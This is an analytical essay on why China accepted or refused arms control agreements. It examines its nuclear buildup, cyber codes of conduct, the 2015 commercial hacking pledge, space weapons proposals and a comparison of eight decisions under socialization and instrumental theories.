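China's arms control commitments cannot explain why its nuclear buildup began when it did, because it belonged to the NPT and had signed the test ban both before and after 2020. The test ban also does not stop a country from making more of the warheads it already has. The factors that realists emphasise did change. China grew far richer after 1996, and the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defences in 2002 and the one that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

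In Chinese books and journals meant for military officers, Johnston found support for "limited deterrence", which requires nuclear forces large and varied enough to deter or control a war at several levels, not merely to destroy some cities in revenge. Some writers discussed launching missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrived, and some hinted that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first made deterrence harder. Johnston found that none of these sources explicitly endorsed a minimum deterrent, though he allowed that they might differ from classified doctrine.

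Much of what China has built since 2020 resembles what those officers wanted. The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to launch on warning. China's satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. If the officers' texts did reflect the army's wishes, the army still wanted the same things after thirty years of treaty membership, when it had the money to build them.

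This does not refute Johnston, because the officials he thought had been persuaded were diplomats, and he expected China's arms control preferences to permit modernization. But it shows that persuading some diplomats may have little effect on nuclear forces.

### Why China is building

M. Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Langset Trøan argue that China expanded its nuclear arsenal because its strategists came to doubt that a small force could still retaliate after an American attack. They attribute this doubt to improvements in American missile defences and in the precise conventional weapons that the United States could use against Chinese launchers.

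The silos make sense as a response to this fear. To be sure of destroying them, an attacker might aim two warheads at each. That would take 700 warheads for 350 silos, about half of the roughly 1,370 that the United States keeps on its ballistic missiles. The United States would still have to deal with China's mobile missiles and submarines, and with Russia. The silos would use up American warheads even if some of them were empty. Kristensen and Korda also think that China has not put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new fields. Missiles whose warheads can each hit a separate target are especially useful for destroying an enemy's silos in a first strike, so a government planning one would probably have used them.

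Fear explains the form of the buildup well but its timing less well, since American missile defences had worried China since the 1990s. A buildup driven by fear also has no natural upper limit. Some Americans now want to deploy more warheads to target China's new silos, and Trump plans a missile defence system called Golden Dome, which SIPRI says may cost $1.2 trillion. Chinese planners can cite both as reasons to build more.

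China may also be expanding its arsenal for status. It wants its armed forces to match American ones technologically by 2050, and at a military parade in September 2025 it showed several nuclear missiles for the first time. Such displays earn prestige, but they also serve deterrence. China does not disclose how many warheads it has, as it probably would if it were building them mainly for prestige.

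China may also be expanding its arsenal to gain bargaining chips. It has more to trade than it had in 2020, and if Trump's account is accurate, it has already offered to stop in exchange for American cuts. Its agreement to a dialogue fits this motive, and so does its long refusal, because a country that expects to be stronger in 2030 does better to negotiate then. A Chinese offer with specific numbers would be good evidence for this motive, but none has appeared in public.

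Xi's preferences might explain the timing of the buildup, because earlier leaders had the technical capacity to expand and did not use much of it. But on the Pentagon's figures, the stockpile was still in the low 200s eight years after Xi took power. He may still have decided on the buildup early, since silos and warhead production take years to plan. Without records of the leadership's discussions, no one can separate his wishes from the advice he received or from what China could newly afford.

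These motives can operate together. Kristensen and Korda say several usually lie behind any country's nuclear modernization, and they think the wish for a secure ability to retaliate is perhaps the most important. That seems right for China. Fear explains the silos, submarines and early warning system, but concern about relative gains better explains the refusal to negotiate about them.

### Whether a socialized state would have held back

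No treaty limits how many warheads China can build, as its defenders point out. The NPT sets no ceiling, and the test ban covers only explosions, so even a secret test in June 2020 would not make the new warheads illegal. But the NPT obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. China has refused three-way talks since 2019 while expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, which is hard to reconcile with that duty. It can answer that it has proposed negotiations on no first use, and that the United States and Russia let their last treaty lapse.

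Much also depends on which group's norms China was supposed to absorb. The other recognized nuclear powers currently set a poor example of restraint. In 2021 Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 and said it would stop publishing some of its figures. In March 2026 France ordered an increase and stopped publishing the size of its arsenal. China's early warning system appears to work much like the American and Russian ones, with radars to confirm what the satellites detect. One could say that China has absorbed the norms of the other nuclear powers, and that those norms do not favor restraint.

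That defence fits 2026 better than it fits the years when China planned the silos. The United States and Russia were then complying with New START and exchanging data on their forces. If China had absorbed the group's norms by then, it would have been moving toward limits and openness.

China's new missile silos are weak evidence about whether it internalized arms control norms, because a government that felt threatened might have needed more missiles whatever it believed. China's response to other countries' alarm is better evidence. A government that believed in the "mutual security" its diplomats promoted in the 1990s could have built the silos and still explained what they were for, given a rough total for its warheads or agreed to notify the United States of missile launches.

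China did little of this. In 2016 it stopped sending the International Atomic Energy Agency its yearly figures on civilian plutonium, which other countries still report. Fu Cong's argument that secrecy protects a weaker force is reasonable for the location of mobile missiles, but it hardly applies to civilian plutonium or to silos that anyone can see in commercial satellite images.

China still shows some restraint in that it has kept its no-first-use policy, stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, and has put multiple warheads on fewer missiles than it could. This is weak evidence of socialization, because China promised no first use in 1964 and has stored warheads separately for decades. Separate storage may now be weakening, since Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 warheads are with operational forces.

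From the mid-1980s, semi-official meetings trained young Chinese scholars in arms control and let missile force officers hear foreign views. After more than thirty years of such contact, Wu still describes a China that distrusts arms control and has yet to learn to value reassurance. A defender of the socialization reading could reply that the contact stopped too soon. China observed an international project on verifying disarmament from 2014 to 2017 and then left it. In 2019, the Pentagon stopped supporting the meetings that included officials because the official talks had made no progress. Wu thinks the meetings were valuable and wants more of them.

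## Cyber and outer space: China as an author of rules

While China was refusing to negotiate over its warheads, it was proposing rules for computer networks, space weapons and security in general. This made it a norm shaper, a state that tries to write or rewrite international rules instead of accepting or rejecting existing ones. Scholars developed both the socialization and the instrumental reading to explain why China joined treaties written by other states. A state that drafts rules chooses what they cover and leave out, so its drafts can reveal more about its aims than its decisions to sign other states' treaties.

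### Two-way socialization and its rival

In 2012 the political scientist Xiaoyu Pu argued that socialization is a two-way process. Emerging powers adopt some existing norms and change others, and established powers may adopt norms from the newcomers. Stuenkel's review of Pu's article, *Who will make the rules in tomorrow's world?* (2012), criticizes the Western call for China to become a "responsible stakeholder" because it leaves emerging powers only two options, to integrate responsibly or to confront irresponsibly. *Socialisation* (Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan, 2022) cites later work by Johnston finding that China and the United States each contest some parts of the international order and conform to others. This makes it hard to say who is socializing whom.

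The opposing view is that China writes rules that constrain its rivals but not itself. One test of the two views is what China would have had to give up under each proposal. Another is whether China accepted changes that other states wanted. Neither test is conclusive, because every government prefers rules that suit it.

### A code of conduct for cyberspace

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a draft *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011). Subscribing states would promise not to use networks for hostile activities or aggression and not to spread "information weapons", a term the draft did not define. They would also help curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. Subscribing was voluntary, and nobody would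 check whether states complied.

Many of these ideas were originally Russian, so if anyone socialized China on this subject, it may have been Russia. McKune's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015) traces the ideas to principles Russia sent to the UN in 1999. They made little progress there, but the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security body then made up of China, Russia and four Central Asian states, adopted a plan based on them in 2007 and a formal agreement in 2009.

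In January 2015 all six members submitted a revised code. They said it took other countries' comments into account, which it did on free expression, at least in form. The 2011 draft had made the right to share information subject to national law. The new one instead cited the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, although McKune points out that it mostly quoted the passage on permitted restrictions and did not mention privacy.

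The sponsors weakened the security promises in the revised draft. McKune's line-by-line comparison of the two drafts shows that they deleted the references to hostile activities, aggression and information weapons, and substituted a promise not to act against "the task of maintaining international peace and security". They also added a promise not to use networks to destabilize other countries by interfering in their internal affairs. The sponsors thus removed the clause that most resembled arms control and strengthened the protection of governments against foreign information. Four months later, China promised in its published military strategy to speed up the development of a cyber force.

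The code would have required almost nothing new of China, which already controlled what its citizens could read online. It would have required more of the United States, whose companies dominated the internet and whose government supported free expression abroad. The code was useful to China even without being adopted, because Chinese officials often cited it when other countries accused China of hacking. McKune writes that they treated it as if it were proof of good faith.

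### Expert reports and a cybercrime treaty

China accepted more in the UN's groups of government experts on cyber security, which worked by consensus and included American, Russian and Chinese members. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. They also agreed that sovereignty applies there, as China wanted.

The next group's report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), set out eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in peacetime. Another, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), is that states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including "the challenges of attribution". This second norm is sensible, and it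 also helps governments that want to dispute an accusation. The experts only "noted" the code of conduct.

A third group failed in 2017, largely over how the law of self-defence and the law of war apply to cyber operations. China had resisted explicit references to the law of war, arguing that they would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield. In 2021 a new group, with China's agreement, reaffirmed the eleven norms, explained how states could carry them out, and said that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations during armed conflict. This sequence supports Pu fairly well, because China moved toward the Western position on the law of war and Western governments accepted its emphasis on sovereignty. But the norms are voluntary, and the ban on damaging infrastructure does not clearly forbid breaking into a power grid without yet damaging it, which the United States accuses China of doing.

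The UN cybercrime convention is a binding treaty. Russia began the process in 2019 with China's support, and both preferred a new UN text to the Budapest Convention of 2001, which European and other Western governments had written. The General Assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, China signed it and the United States did not.

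Members must outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud, and help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, meaning those punishable by at least four years in prison. Critics fear that governments will use this help to pursue dissidents abroad. Negotiators dropped most of the speech offences that Russia and others had proposed and added human rights safeguards. Russia and China thus got a UN treaty, but a much narrower one than Russia had first wanted.

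China gave up little by signing the convention. It will have to answer requests for evidence, but it may refuse any that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. The convention covers crimes by individuals and companies and does not limit spying by governments.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial theft

China's most demanding cyber commitment was an American idea. For years Chinese hackers had stolen designs and trade secrets from American companies. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* cites a commission that put American losses from intellectual property theft at more than $300 billion a year and attributed 50 to 80 percent of the theft to China. That implies annual losses to Chinese theft of at least $150 billion to $240 billion, though the estimate is rough and Chinese companies would not have gained as much as American ones lost.

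In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions against Chinese companies and officials who profited from this theft. The sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate. On 25 September, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in its published list of results.

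The wording was loose enough that a government could say it had not known about a theft, or that it wanted the data for military reasons. Spying for national security remained acceptable, and many technologies have both military and commercial uses. The two governments agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline, but not to inspections.

This distinction suited Washington, since Obama said at the announcement that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. Beijing had called American complaints hypocritical after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, but it accepted the distinction and repeated the promise to Britain, Canada, Australia and the Group of Twenty large economies. The threat of sanctions explains the first promise more simply than socialization does, although socialization could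 also explain why China adopted a norm it had recently dismissed and helped to spread it.

### Why the intrusions fell

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organizations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that more than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its word, according to the Reuters report *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), published in Fortune.

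But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. FireEye suggests several other causes. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against foreign officials. The timing suggests that American pressure was working before the pledge.

Xi was also bringing the army's hackers under tighter control. His anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state equipment for private business, which may have included selling stolen secrets. At the end of 2015 he moved cyber operations into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. The move came too late to have started the decline, but preparations for it may have contributed.

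The least reassuring explanation is that Chinese hackers became harder to catch. FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly on its customers' networks. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have already planned to move the work from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, and used the pledge to win diplomatic credit for the change. *Careful What You Wish for* (2018), from the Washington research institute CNAS, similarly concludes that the threat was "transformed, not diminished".

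These explanations are compatible. The pledge may also have prolonged a decline it did not cause. CyberScoop reported that the US intelligence director still described Chinese activity in 2017 as "significantly lower" than before September 2015. All of these explanations could be true even if Chinese leaders never believed that commercial theft was wrong. Segal and Laskai report that as Chinese hacking fell in the United States, it increased in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. If Chinese leaders had internalized the norm, hacking would probably have fallen everywhere.

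### How the pledge came apart

In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. Prosecutors said the theft from Trimble took place in the months just after the pledge, but did not allege that the government had ordered it.

American officials at first disagreed about whether China had broken its 2015 agreement on espionage. In spring 2018, in a report used to justify tariffs, the US trade representative said it had. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" the matter (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he added that attacks had fallen "dramatically"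 since 2015, the South China Morning Post reported. The following month the United States indicted two hackers who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, and Britain and other allies joined the accusation.

Segal and Laskai suggest that theft returned either because China never meant to stop or because it saw little reason to keep the pledge once Washington had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The theft from Trimble favours the first explanation, since it came long before the tariffs, but it may have been the work of a single company acting on its own. On either explanation, China's compliance depended on what it expected to gain or on whether it would get caught. The return of theft is some of the clearest evidence in the record for the instrumental reading, even though the pledge was a political promise and not a treaty.

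The latest public accusations mostly concern spying on government agencies, which would not break the 2015 pledge, although some of these agencies hold research with commercial value. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains used by two hacking tools, QScan and QTRouter. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) names the company behind them as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the army, according to investigators cited in Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA*, and its targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy.

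A Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that the accusation lacked evidence and called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). He also accused Washington of hacking China's national time service and preparing for large-scale sabotage. Chinese officials now make much the same complaint about infrastructure that American officials make about China, so the two sides share a vocabulary, though each uses it only against the other.

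In November China rejected similar charges from the Netherlands and a British forecast that China would routinely use AI in hacking by 2028. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that cyber risks created by AI required new rules written at the UN, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). Eleven years earlier, McKune had noticed the same pattern of China answering accusations with calls for new rules.

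### Weapons in space

On 11 January 2007 China fired a ground-launched missile at one of its old weather satellites and destroyed it about 860 kilometres above the Earth. The collision left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. The Foreign Ministry took twelve days to confirm the test, and some foreign observers suspected that its diplomats had not known about it beforehand.

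Thirteen months later China and Russia presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament. Members would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against objects there. The draft did not forbid states to build, keep or test ground-based anti-satellite missiles. The 2014 revision defined force as an act meant to damage another state's space objects, so China could have repeated its 2007 test without breaking the treaty.

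The United States made this its main objection to both drafts. It also objected that the drafts had no means of verification, which China and Russia proposed to leave to a later protocol. Verification would be difficult in any case, because inspectors could not tell the purpose of some satellites by looking at them. In 2022, for instance, a Chinese satellite towed a dead one out of the way, and it could presumably have disabled a working one.

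The draft fits the view that China writes rules to bind its rivals. It would have banned interceptors in orbit, which the United States is now planning for its Golden Dome missile defence, but allowed the ground-based missiles that China had just tested. China would have given up any plans for its own orbital weapons, a small sacrifice in 2008 that might have become substantial later.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, air or sea, and it asked other states to do the same. That December the General Assembly endorsed the idea in a resolution, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. China objected that the resolution covered only testing and left states free to develop, deploy and use the same weapons, a complaint similar to the one it had made about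 nuclear test bans in the 1960s. The American proposal could also be criticized as convenient, because the United States had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and had little to lose by stopping.

China is not known to have destroyed a satellite since 2007, and debris could damage the more than one thousand satellites it now has. If it plans no more destructive tests, the moratorium would have barely constrained it. Unlike the draft treaty, the moratorium would also have been easy to verify, because debris is visible from the ground. China may have wanted to keep the option of further tests, to support Russia, which had destroyed a satellite in 2021, or to protect its own draft from a rival.

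The vote is also evidence against social influence, since China opposed most of the developing countries whose approval it had apparently valued when it signed the nuclear test ban. On Johnston's theory, shame has less force in bodies that vote, such as the General Assembly, but China could still have abstained, as India did. China did abstain in April 2024, when Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. It had first supported a failed Russian amendment that would have extended the resolution to all weapons in space.

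### The Global Security Initiative

Xi proposed the Global Security Initiative in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its principles include respect for sovereignty, peaceful settlement of disputes, and "indivisible security", meaning that no country should make itself safer at another's expense. China published a paper explaining the principles in February 2023.

Countries that endorse the initiative take on no specific duties, but following its principles would require a good deal from the United States. China uses them to criticize military alliances, "bloc confrontation" and sanctions that the UN has not approved. Giving these up would deprive Washington of much of its influence in Asia, whereas China has few allies to lose. The same principles could restrain China if its neighbours applied them to its coast guard in the South China Sea, but the initiative provides no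 way to do so.

The history of the initiative's language supports the socialization reading. Chinese diplomats began to use two of its terms, "common" and "cooperative" security, in the ASEAN Regional Forum in the 1990s. A third, "indivisible" security, comes from the European security agreement of 1975. China has kept these borrowed ideas for almost thirty years and now promotes them as its own, but their main use has shifted from reassuring neighbours to criticizing American alliances.

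### What each proposal would have cost

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What China would give up | What the United States would give up | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct, 2015 version | China and Russia | Very little | Some influence over the internet and online speech abroad | None |
| Cybercrime convention | Russia, with China's support | Some control over evidence | Some control over evidence | None of state spying |
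| Treaty on weapons in space | China and Russia | Future weapons in orbit | Missile interceptors in orbit | Left for later |
| Global Security Initiative | China | Nothing specific | Alliances and sanctions, if taken seriously | None |
| Pledge on commercial theft | United States | A valuable source of technology | Very little, by its own account | Talks only |
| Moratorium on destructive tests | United States | Further tests | Further tests, after two of its own | Debris is visible |

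China's proposals mostly demand less of China than of the United States. The American pledge on theft demanded less of the United States, so China is not alone in writing rules to its own advantage. The stronger evidence against China is that it voted against a moratorium that would have required it to give up little, and apparently broke a far more demanding promise. Pu's idea best fits the talks in which neither country controlled the text, such as those on the UN expert reports and the cybercrime convention. China accepted language there that it had resisted and got some of its own ideas adopted, but it took on few obligations that would be hard to meet.

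A rule that barely restricts the state proposing it may restrict that state more as it grows stronger. Both versions of the code of conduct sought to stop states from using their dominance in resources or core technologies to threaten other countries' security. In 2011 the target was the United States. But in 2023 China began to restrict exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in making chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It was retaliating against American limits on chip exports, which would also have violated the code, and it suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. The code bound no state, so China broke no promise, but once it had such an advantage, it used it despite having proposed a rule against doing so.

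## What the five cases show together

The five cases involve more than five decisions because China sometimes accepted one agreement on a type of weapon and refused another. The table compares eight of them. "Cost" means what China would have to give up, and a cost is high if it could weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

| Decision | Cost to China | Audience | Verification | China's relative position | Outcome |
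|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons treaty, 1984 | Low, or middling if it had a programme | The major powers and many others | None | Weak | Joined; denies an alleged programme |
| Chemical weapons treaty, 1993–97 | Low | Nearly all states | Strong at declared sites | Weak | Joined; declared an old programme and admits inspectors |
| Mines protocol, 1996 | Low | A consensus body that included the major powers | None | Weak | Accepted |
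| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Middling: the chance to catch up in warhead design | Most states, including the other four recognized nuclear powers | Strong for large explosions, weak for very small ones | Weak | Signed and stopped open testing; has not ratified |
| Mine ban, 1997 | Middling: stocks and border defences | 122 signatories, but not the United States or Russia | Weak | Weak | Refused, but stopped exports |
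| Pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Middling: a source of technology | The United States, later the Group of Twenty | Talks only | Rising | Accepted, then apparently broke |
| Warhead limits, since 2019 | High | Mainly the United States | None agreed | Strong, but behind in warheads | Refused |
| Moratorium on destructive satellite tests, 2022 | Low | 155 states in favour; Russia against, India abstaining | Strong, since debris is visible | Strong | Voted against |

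The instrumental reading better explains three of these decisions. A calculating government would refuse to limit its warheads while it was behind, and would break a promise about hacking once that looked profitable. If it had an old biological programme that no inspector could find, it would keep quiet. Social influence better explains why China signed the test ban over its army's objections, and why it stopped selling antipersonnel mines even though it refused to ban them.

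The mines protocol and the chemical treaty fit both readings, because the protocol required little of China and the treaty protected its chemical trade. The satellite vote fits neither well, since China passed up other states' approval in order to keep a right it is not known to have used since 2007. None of the eight decisions clearly shows that China has internalized a norm.

### Which conditions go with acceptance

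The burden an agreement placed on China explains only part of the pattern. China accepted three of the four agreements with a low burden and two of the three with a moderate one, and refused the only one with a high burden. But burden doesn't explain the satellite vote, or why China signed the test ban and refused the mine ban.

China has joined treaties with strict inspections and treaties with none. Verification is therefore a poor guide to what China will join, though a better one to whether it complies afterwards. The main accusations of cheating concern a biological programme, commercial hacking and a very small nuclear test, all of which are hard for outsiders to detect. Poor monitoring also makes a false accusation hard to disprove, so some of this pattern may reflect false accusations rather than cheating.

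North Korea provides similar evidence. Mao, who compared China's response to three norms, classed its enforcement of United Nations sanctions on North Korea as partial. China helped draft these sanctions and kept them narrow for years. By 2013 the UN had blacklisted only 20 entities and 12 individuals over North Korea, compared with 78 and 43 over Iran. After North Korea's tests in 2016, China accepted much broader sanctions. A government official told Mao that China then visibly enforced the rules on coal imports and port visits. But after the international press had praised China for complying, North Korean workers it had sent home returned.

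Mao explains this with three ideas Chinese leaders hold about their country: that it is a socialist state with ties to North Korea, a responsible power, and a great power that needs stability on its borders. Officials may well think this way, but these ideas conflict, so together they could explain almost any level of compliance. The official's account suggests a simpler explanation, that China enforced the sanctions where other states were watching. But that account comes from only one person, and Mao's other two norms, on climate change and maritime disputes, do not concern weapons.

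China's relative position also correlates with whether it accepted an agreement. It accepted four of the five agreements it faced before 2000 and only one of the three since. This is roughly what Goldstein's theory predicts for a state that reassures others while it is weak.

The best single guide to China's decisions is the audience, though which states are in it matters more than how many. In seven of the eight decisions, China accepted an agreement if the other four recognized nuclear powers accepted it too, and refused if any of them stayed out. The exception is the hacking pledge, which China made under threat of sanctions. The rule also fits two facts outside the table. China joined the NPT after France had said it would, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban.

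Both readings can explain this rule. A government that fears shame dislikes being the only great power outside a treaty, and a government concerned with relative gains wants the treaty to restrict its rivals too. The test ban somewhat supports the first explanation, because equal restrictions left China behind. The 2026 Foreign Affairs essay *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* also argues that Beijing has responded more to collective pressure and global norms than to American demands alone. That pressure is weaker now that, as Asia Times reports, all five recognized nuclear powers are expanding their nuclear capabilities.

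### How much eight decisions can prove

These patterns rest on very little evidence. The four conditions in the table would allow 16 combinations even if each had only two possible values, and eight decisions could cover at most half of them. A rule that fits seven of the eight decisions is also less impressive when someone found it by looking at the results. The decisions aren't independent either, since much the same officials handled the test ban and both mine treaties within two years.

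Scholars chose many of the cases to test their theories. Johnston studied the test ban and landmines to see whether social influence worked, and Medeiros studied exports to see whether American pressure did. Hardly anyone studies the agreements that diplomats never proposed because they expected China to refuse. If there were many of these, China's actual rate of acceptance would be lower than it appears from the table.

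Combining the eight results into one grade for China's trustworthiness would also be a mistake. In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) argues that there are separate international orders for matters such as trade, human rights, the environment and military affairs, rather than a single order that a state either supports or rejects. China supports some of these orders, opposes others and partly supports the rest. In his essay defending engagement, Johnston rates China's support as highest for sovereignty and the United Nations, moderate for trade, and lowest for the rules on how governments should treat their own people politically.

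This is a good reason not to infer China's conduct on weapons from its conduct on human rights. But the table shows that China's conduct varies widely even within arms control, so the category is too broad to predict much. Johnston's ranking describes China's conduct but doesn't explain it. China gives the strongest support to norms that protect its government from interference and the least to norms that would restrict it, as the instrumental reading predicts.

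### When status tips the decision

A combination of the two readings fits the eight decisions better than either alone. On this account, China joins agreements for ordinary reasons when they require little sacrifice, and refuses any that would endanger its ability to retaliate. In some of the cases in between, China decides based on approval and shame.

The decision rule for compliance shows how this could work. Suppose an agreement brings China 3 units of material benefit and avoided punishment, and at most 3 units of status. China would accept a loss of 2 units without social pressure, and a loss of 5 only with it. It would refuse a loss of 9 however many states complained. These numbers are invented, but the assumption that status has an upper limit is important.

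The account would be proved wrong if China accepted a cap that made its own strategists doubt they could retaliate, and got only praise in return. It would also be proved wrong if China were the only recognized nuclear power to refuse an agreement that required little of it, or if China made a moderate sacrifice that nobody rewarded or noticed.

The satellite vote comes close to proving the account wrong. A defender could say that China was not alone, because Russia voted with it. That is a fair defence, since Johnston had already argued that isolation is what hurts. A defender could also argue that weapons against satellites protect China's deterrent, because American missile defences depend on satellites. That may be true, but an observer has to estimate what China would lose by agreeing before it makes its decision, using what Chinese strategists have written.

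The case of warhead limits weakens the combined account. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, writes that shortly before foreign researchers found the new missile silos, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, still thought China's deterrent was largely credible and implied that it needed only modest improvements. If they were right, China could have accepted a generous cap and still been able to retaliate, so its refusal must have had another cause.

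Zhao thinks the cause of China's nuclear buildup was mainly political. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's "great power status", and Zhao argues that Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington accept China's rise. If so, China now expects to gain respect by building missiles, whereas in 1996 it could look like a responsible great power by signing a treaty. The combined account can allow for this change, but it then has to specify whose respect China's leaders want most.

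Analysts also disagree about what would lead China to negotiate. Clarke (2025) suggests that China may consider arms control with the United States only once it has at least reached parity. Zhao finds no evidence in senior Chinese leaders' statements that they want parity, and notes that they speak of "asymmetric" ways to balance a stronger enemy. If China accepted a cap well below the American level once its silos made it feel secure, that would support the combined account and show Clarke's suggestion to be wrong. For now, both predict that China will not agree to limits, and experts quoted in The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) saw little chance of an agreement in the short term.

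Domestic politics offers a rival explanation. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (Weiss and Wallace 2021) argues that China's conduct depends on how closely an issue affects the Communist Party's survival and how divided domestic interests are over it. Weiss and Wallace attribute China's refusal to join the mine ban to the army, which cared a great deal about mines while hardly anyone else did. They think nonproliferation matters little to the Party's survival but divides domestic interests, so the government cooperates while Chinese companies undermine its promises.

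The domestic explanation accounts well for China's uneven export record. It also gives a reason the test ban turned out differently from the mine ban, since the Foreign Ministry argued hard against the army over testing. But the ministry's main argument was about China's image abroad, so the domestic explanation depends partly on foreign pressure.

### What changed under Xi

Since Xi took power in 2012, China has become stronger, its rivalry with the United States has worsened, and he has taken personal control of more decisions. Because these changes happened at the same time, their effects are hard to separate.

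The timing helps somewhat. In December 2012, within weeks of taking power, Xi told the commanders of China's missile force to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. Relations with Washington grew much worse only later in the decade, and in March 2021 Xi told the armed forces to "accelerate" their work on strategic deterrence. Zhao concludes that Xi first decided to strengthen the nuclear forces because he expected American hostility, then sped up when it came. Zhao also thinks Xi's own policies helped produce that hostility.

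American weapons alone do not explain the change. China did not greatly expand its arsenal when the United States announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, or when it left the treaty restricting such defences in 2002, though China was also much poorer then.

The specialists who once argued for arms control seem to have lost much of their influence. According to Zhao, experts held a modest debate around 2016 about whether China should expand its nuclear forces, but Xi's wishes made it irrelevant. Some senior civilian experts later doubted the wisdom of building so many silos, but the military's view prevailed and they eventually fell silent. New secrecy rules also cut many specialists off from official discussions, and some learned about the silos only from foreign researchers.

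Leveringhaus (2025), in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, also finds that the community of nuclear experts has shrunk and become more politicized since 2012. This community helped bring about the test ban signature. Some causes are ordinary, such as retirement and pandemic travel limits, and others are political, such as the growing role of Party committees in universities. Leveringhaus calls the effects "as yet unknown" and warns against assuming that younger, more political experts will want larger forces or oppose arms control.

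These two accounts are not fully independent, because Leveringhaus cites Zhao for several points. Zhao's account also relies partly on private conversations and on a Rocket Force professor's report of what Xi said in closed meetings. Chinese experts interviewed for The Diplomat's *From Washington to Beijing a Nuclear Tit for Tat* (2025), however, saw no change in China's nuclear strategy. But if Zhao is right that many experts no longer know the government's plans, their opinion is weak evidence.

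### Whether socialization failed, wore off or was never tested

The history of the term "strategic stability" supports the view that socialization never changed how China's leaders thought. In American usage, the term means a situation in which neither side has much reason to strike first or to build more weapons. Zhao writes that many Chinese nuclear experts largely accepted this meaning but that political leaders never did. To them, it means a stable overall relationship in which the United States accepts China's political system and respects its core interests. Brookings' *Chinese Perspectives on Strategic Stability Engagement with the United States* describes the same division among scholars and reports that the broader view has wide influence among foreign policy practitioners.

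Socialization may have worn off as the people through whom it influenced policy retired or lost access to decisions. The decline of the expert community fits this explanation, but if it were right, China would probably also have become less cooperative in the agreements it had already joined. In 2019 Johnston thought China was no less supportive of these agreements than in 1997. It still admits chemical inspectors and files its yearly biological reports, although it has voted against several OPCW budgets. Cooperation has generally held up better where it was already routine than where China faced a new decision.

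The third possibility is that nobody knew how strong the socialization was, because China had not faced a decision that required it to give up much. China kept its arsenal small for decades when it could have built more, but Zhao traces this restraint to Mao and Deng, who told officials to keep the nuclear force modest. Mao died before China had joined any arms control forum, so his restraint could not have come from taking part in one. The specialists had the most influence in the 1990s, when the most demanding decision they faced was the test ban, and they won that argument by appealing to China's image and interests.

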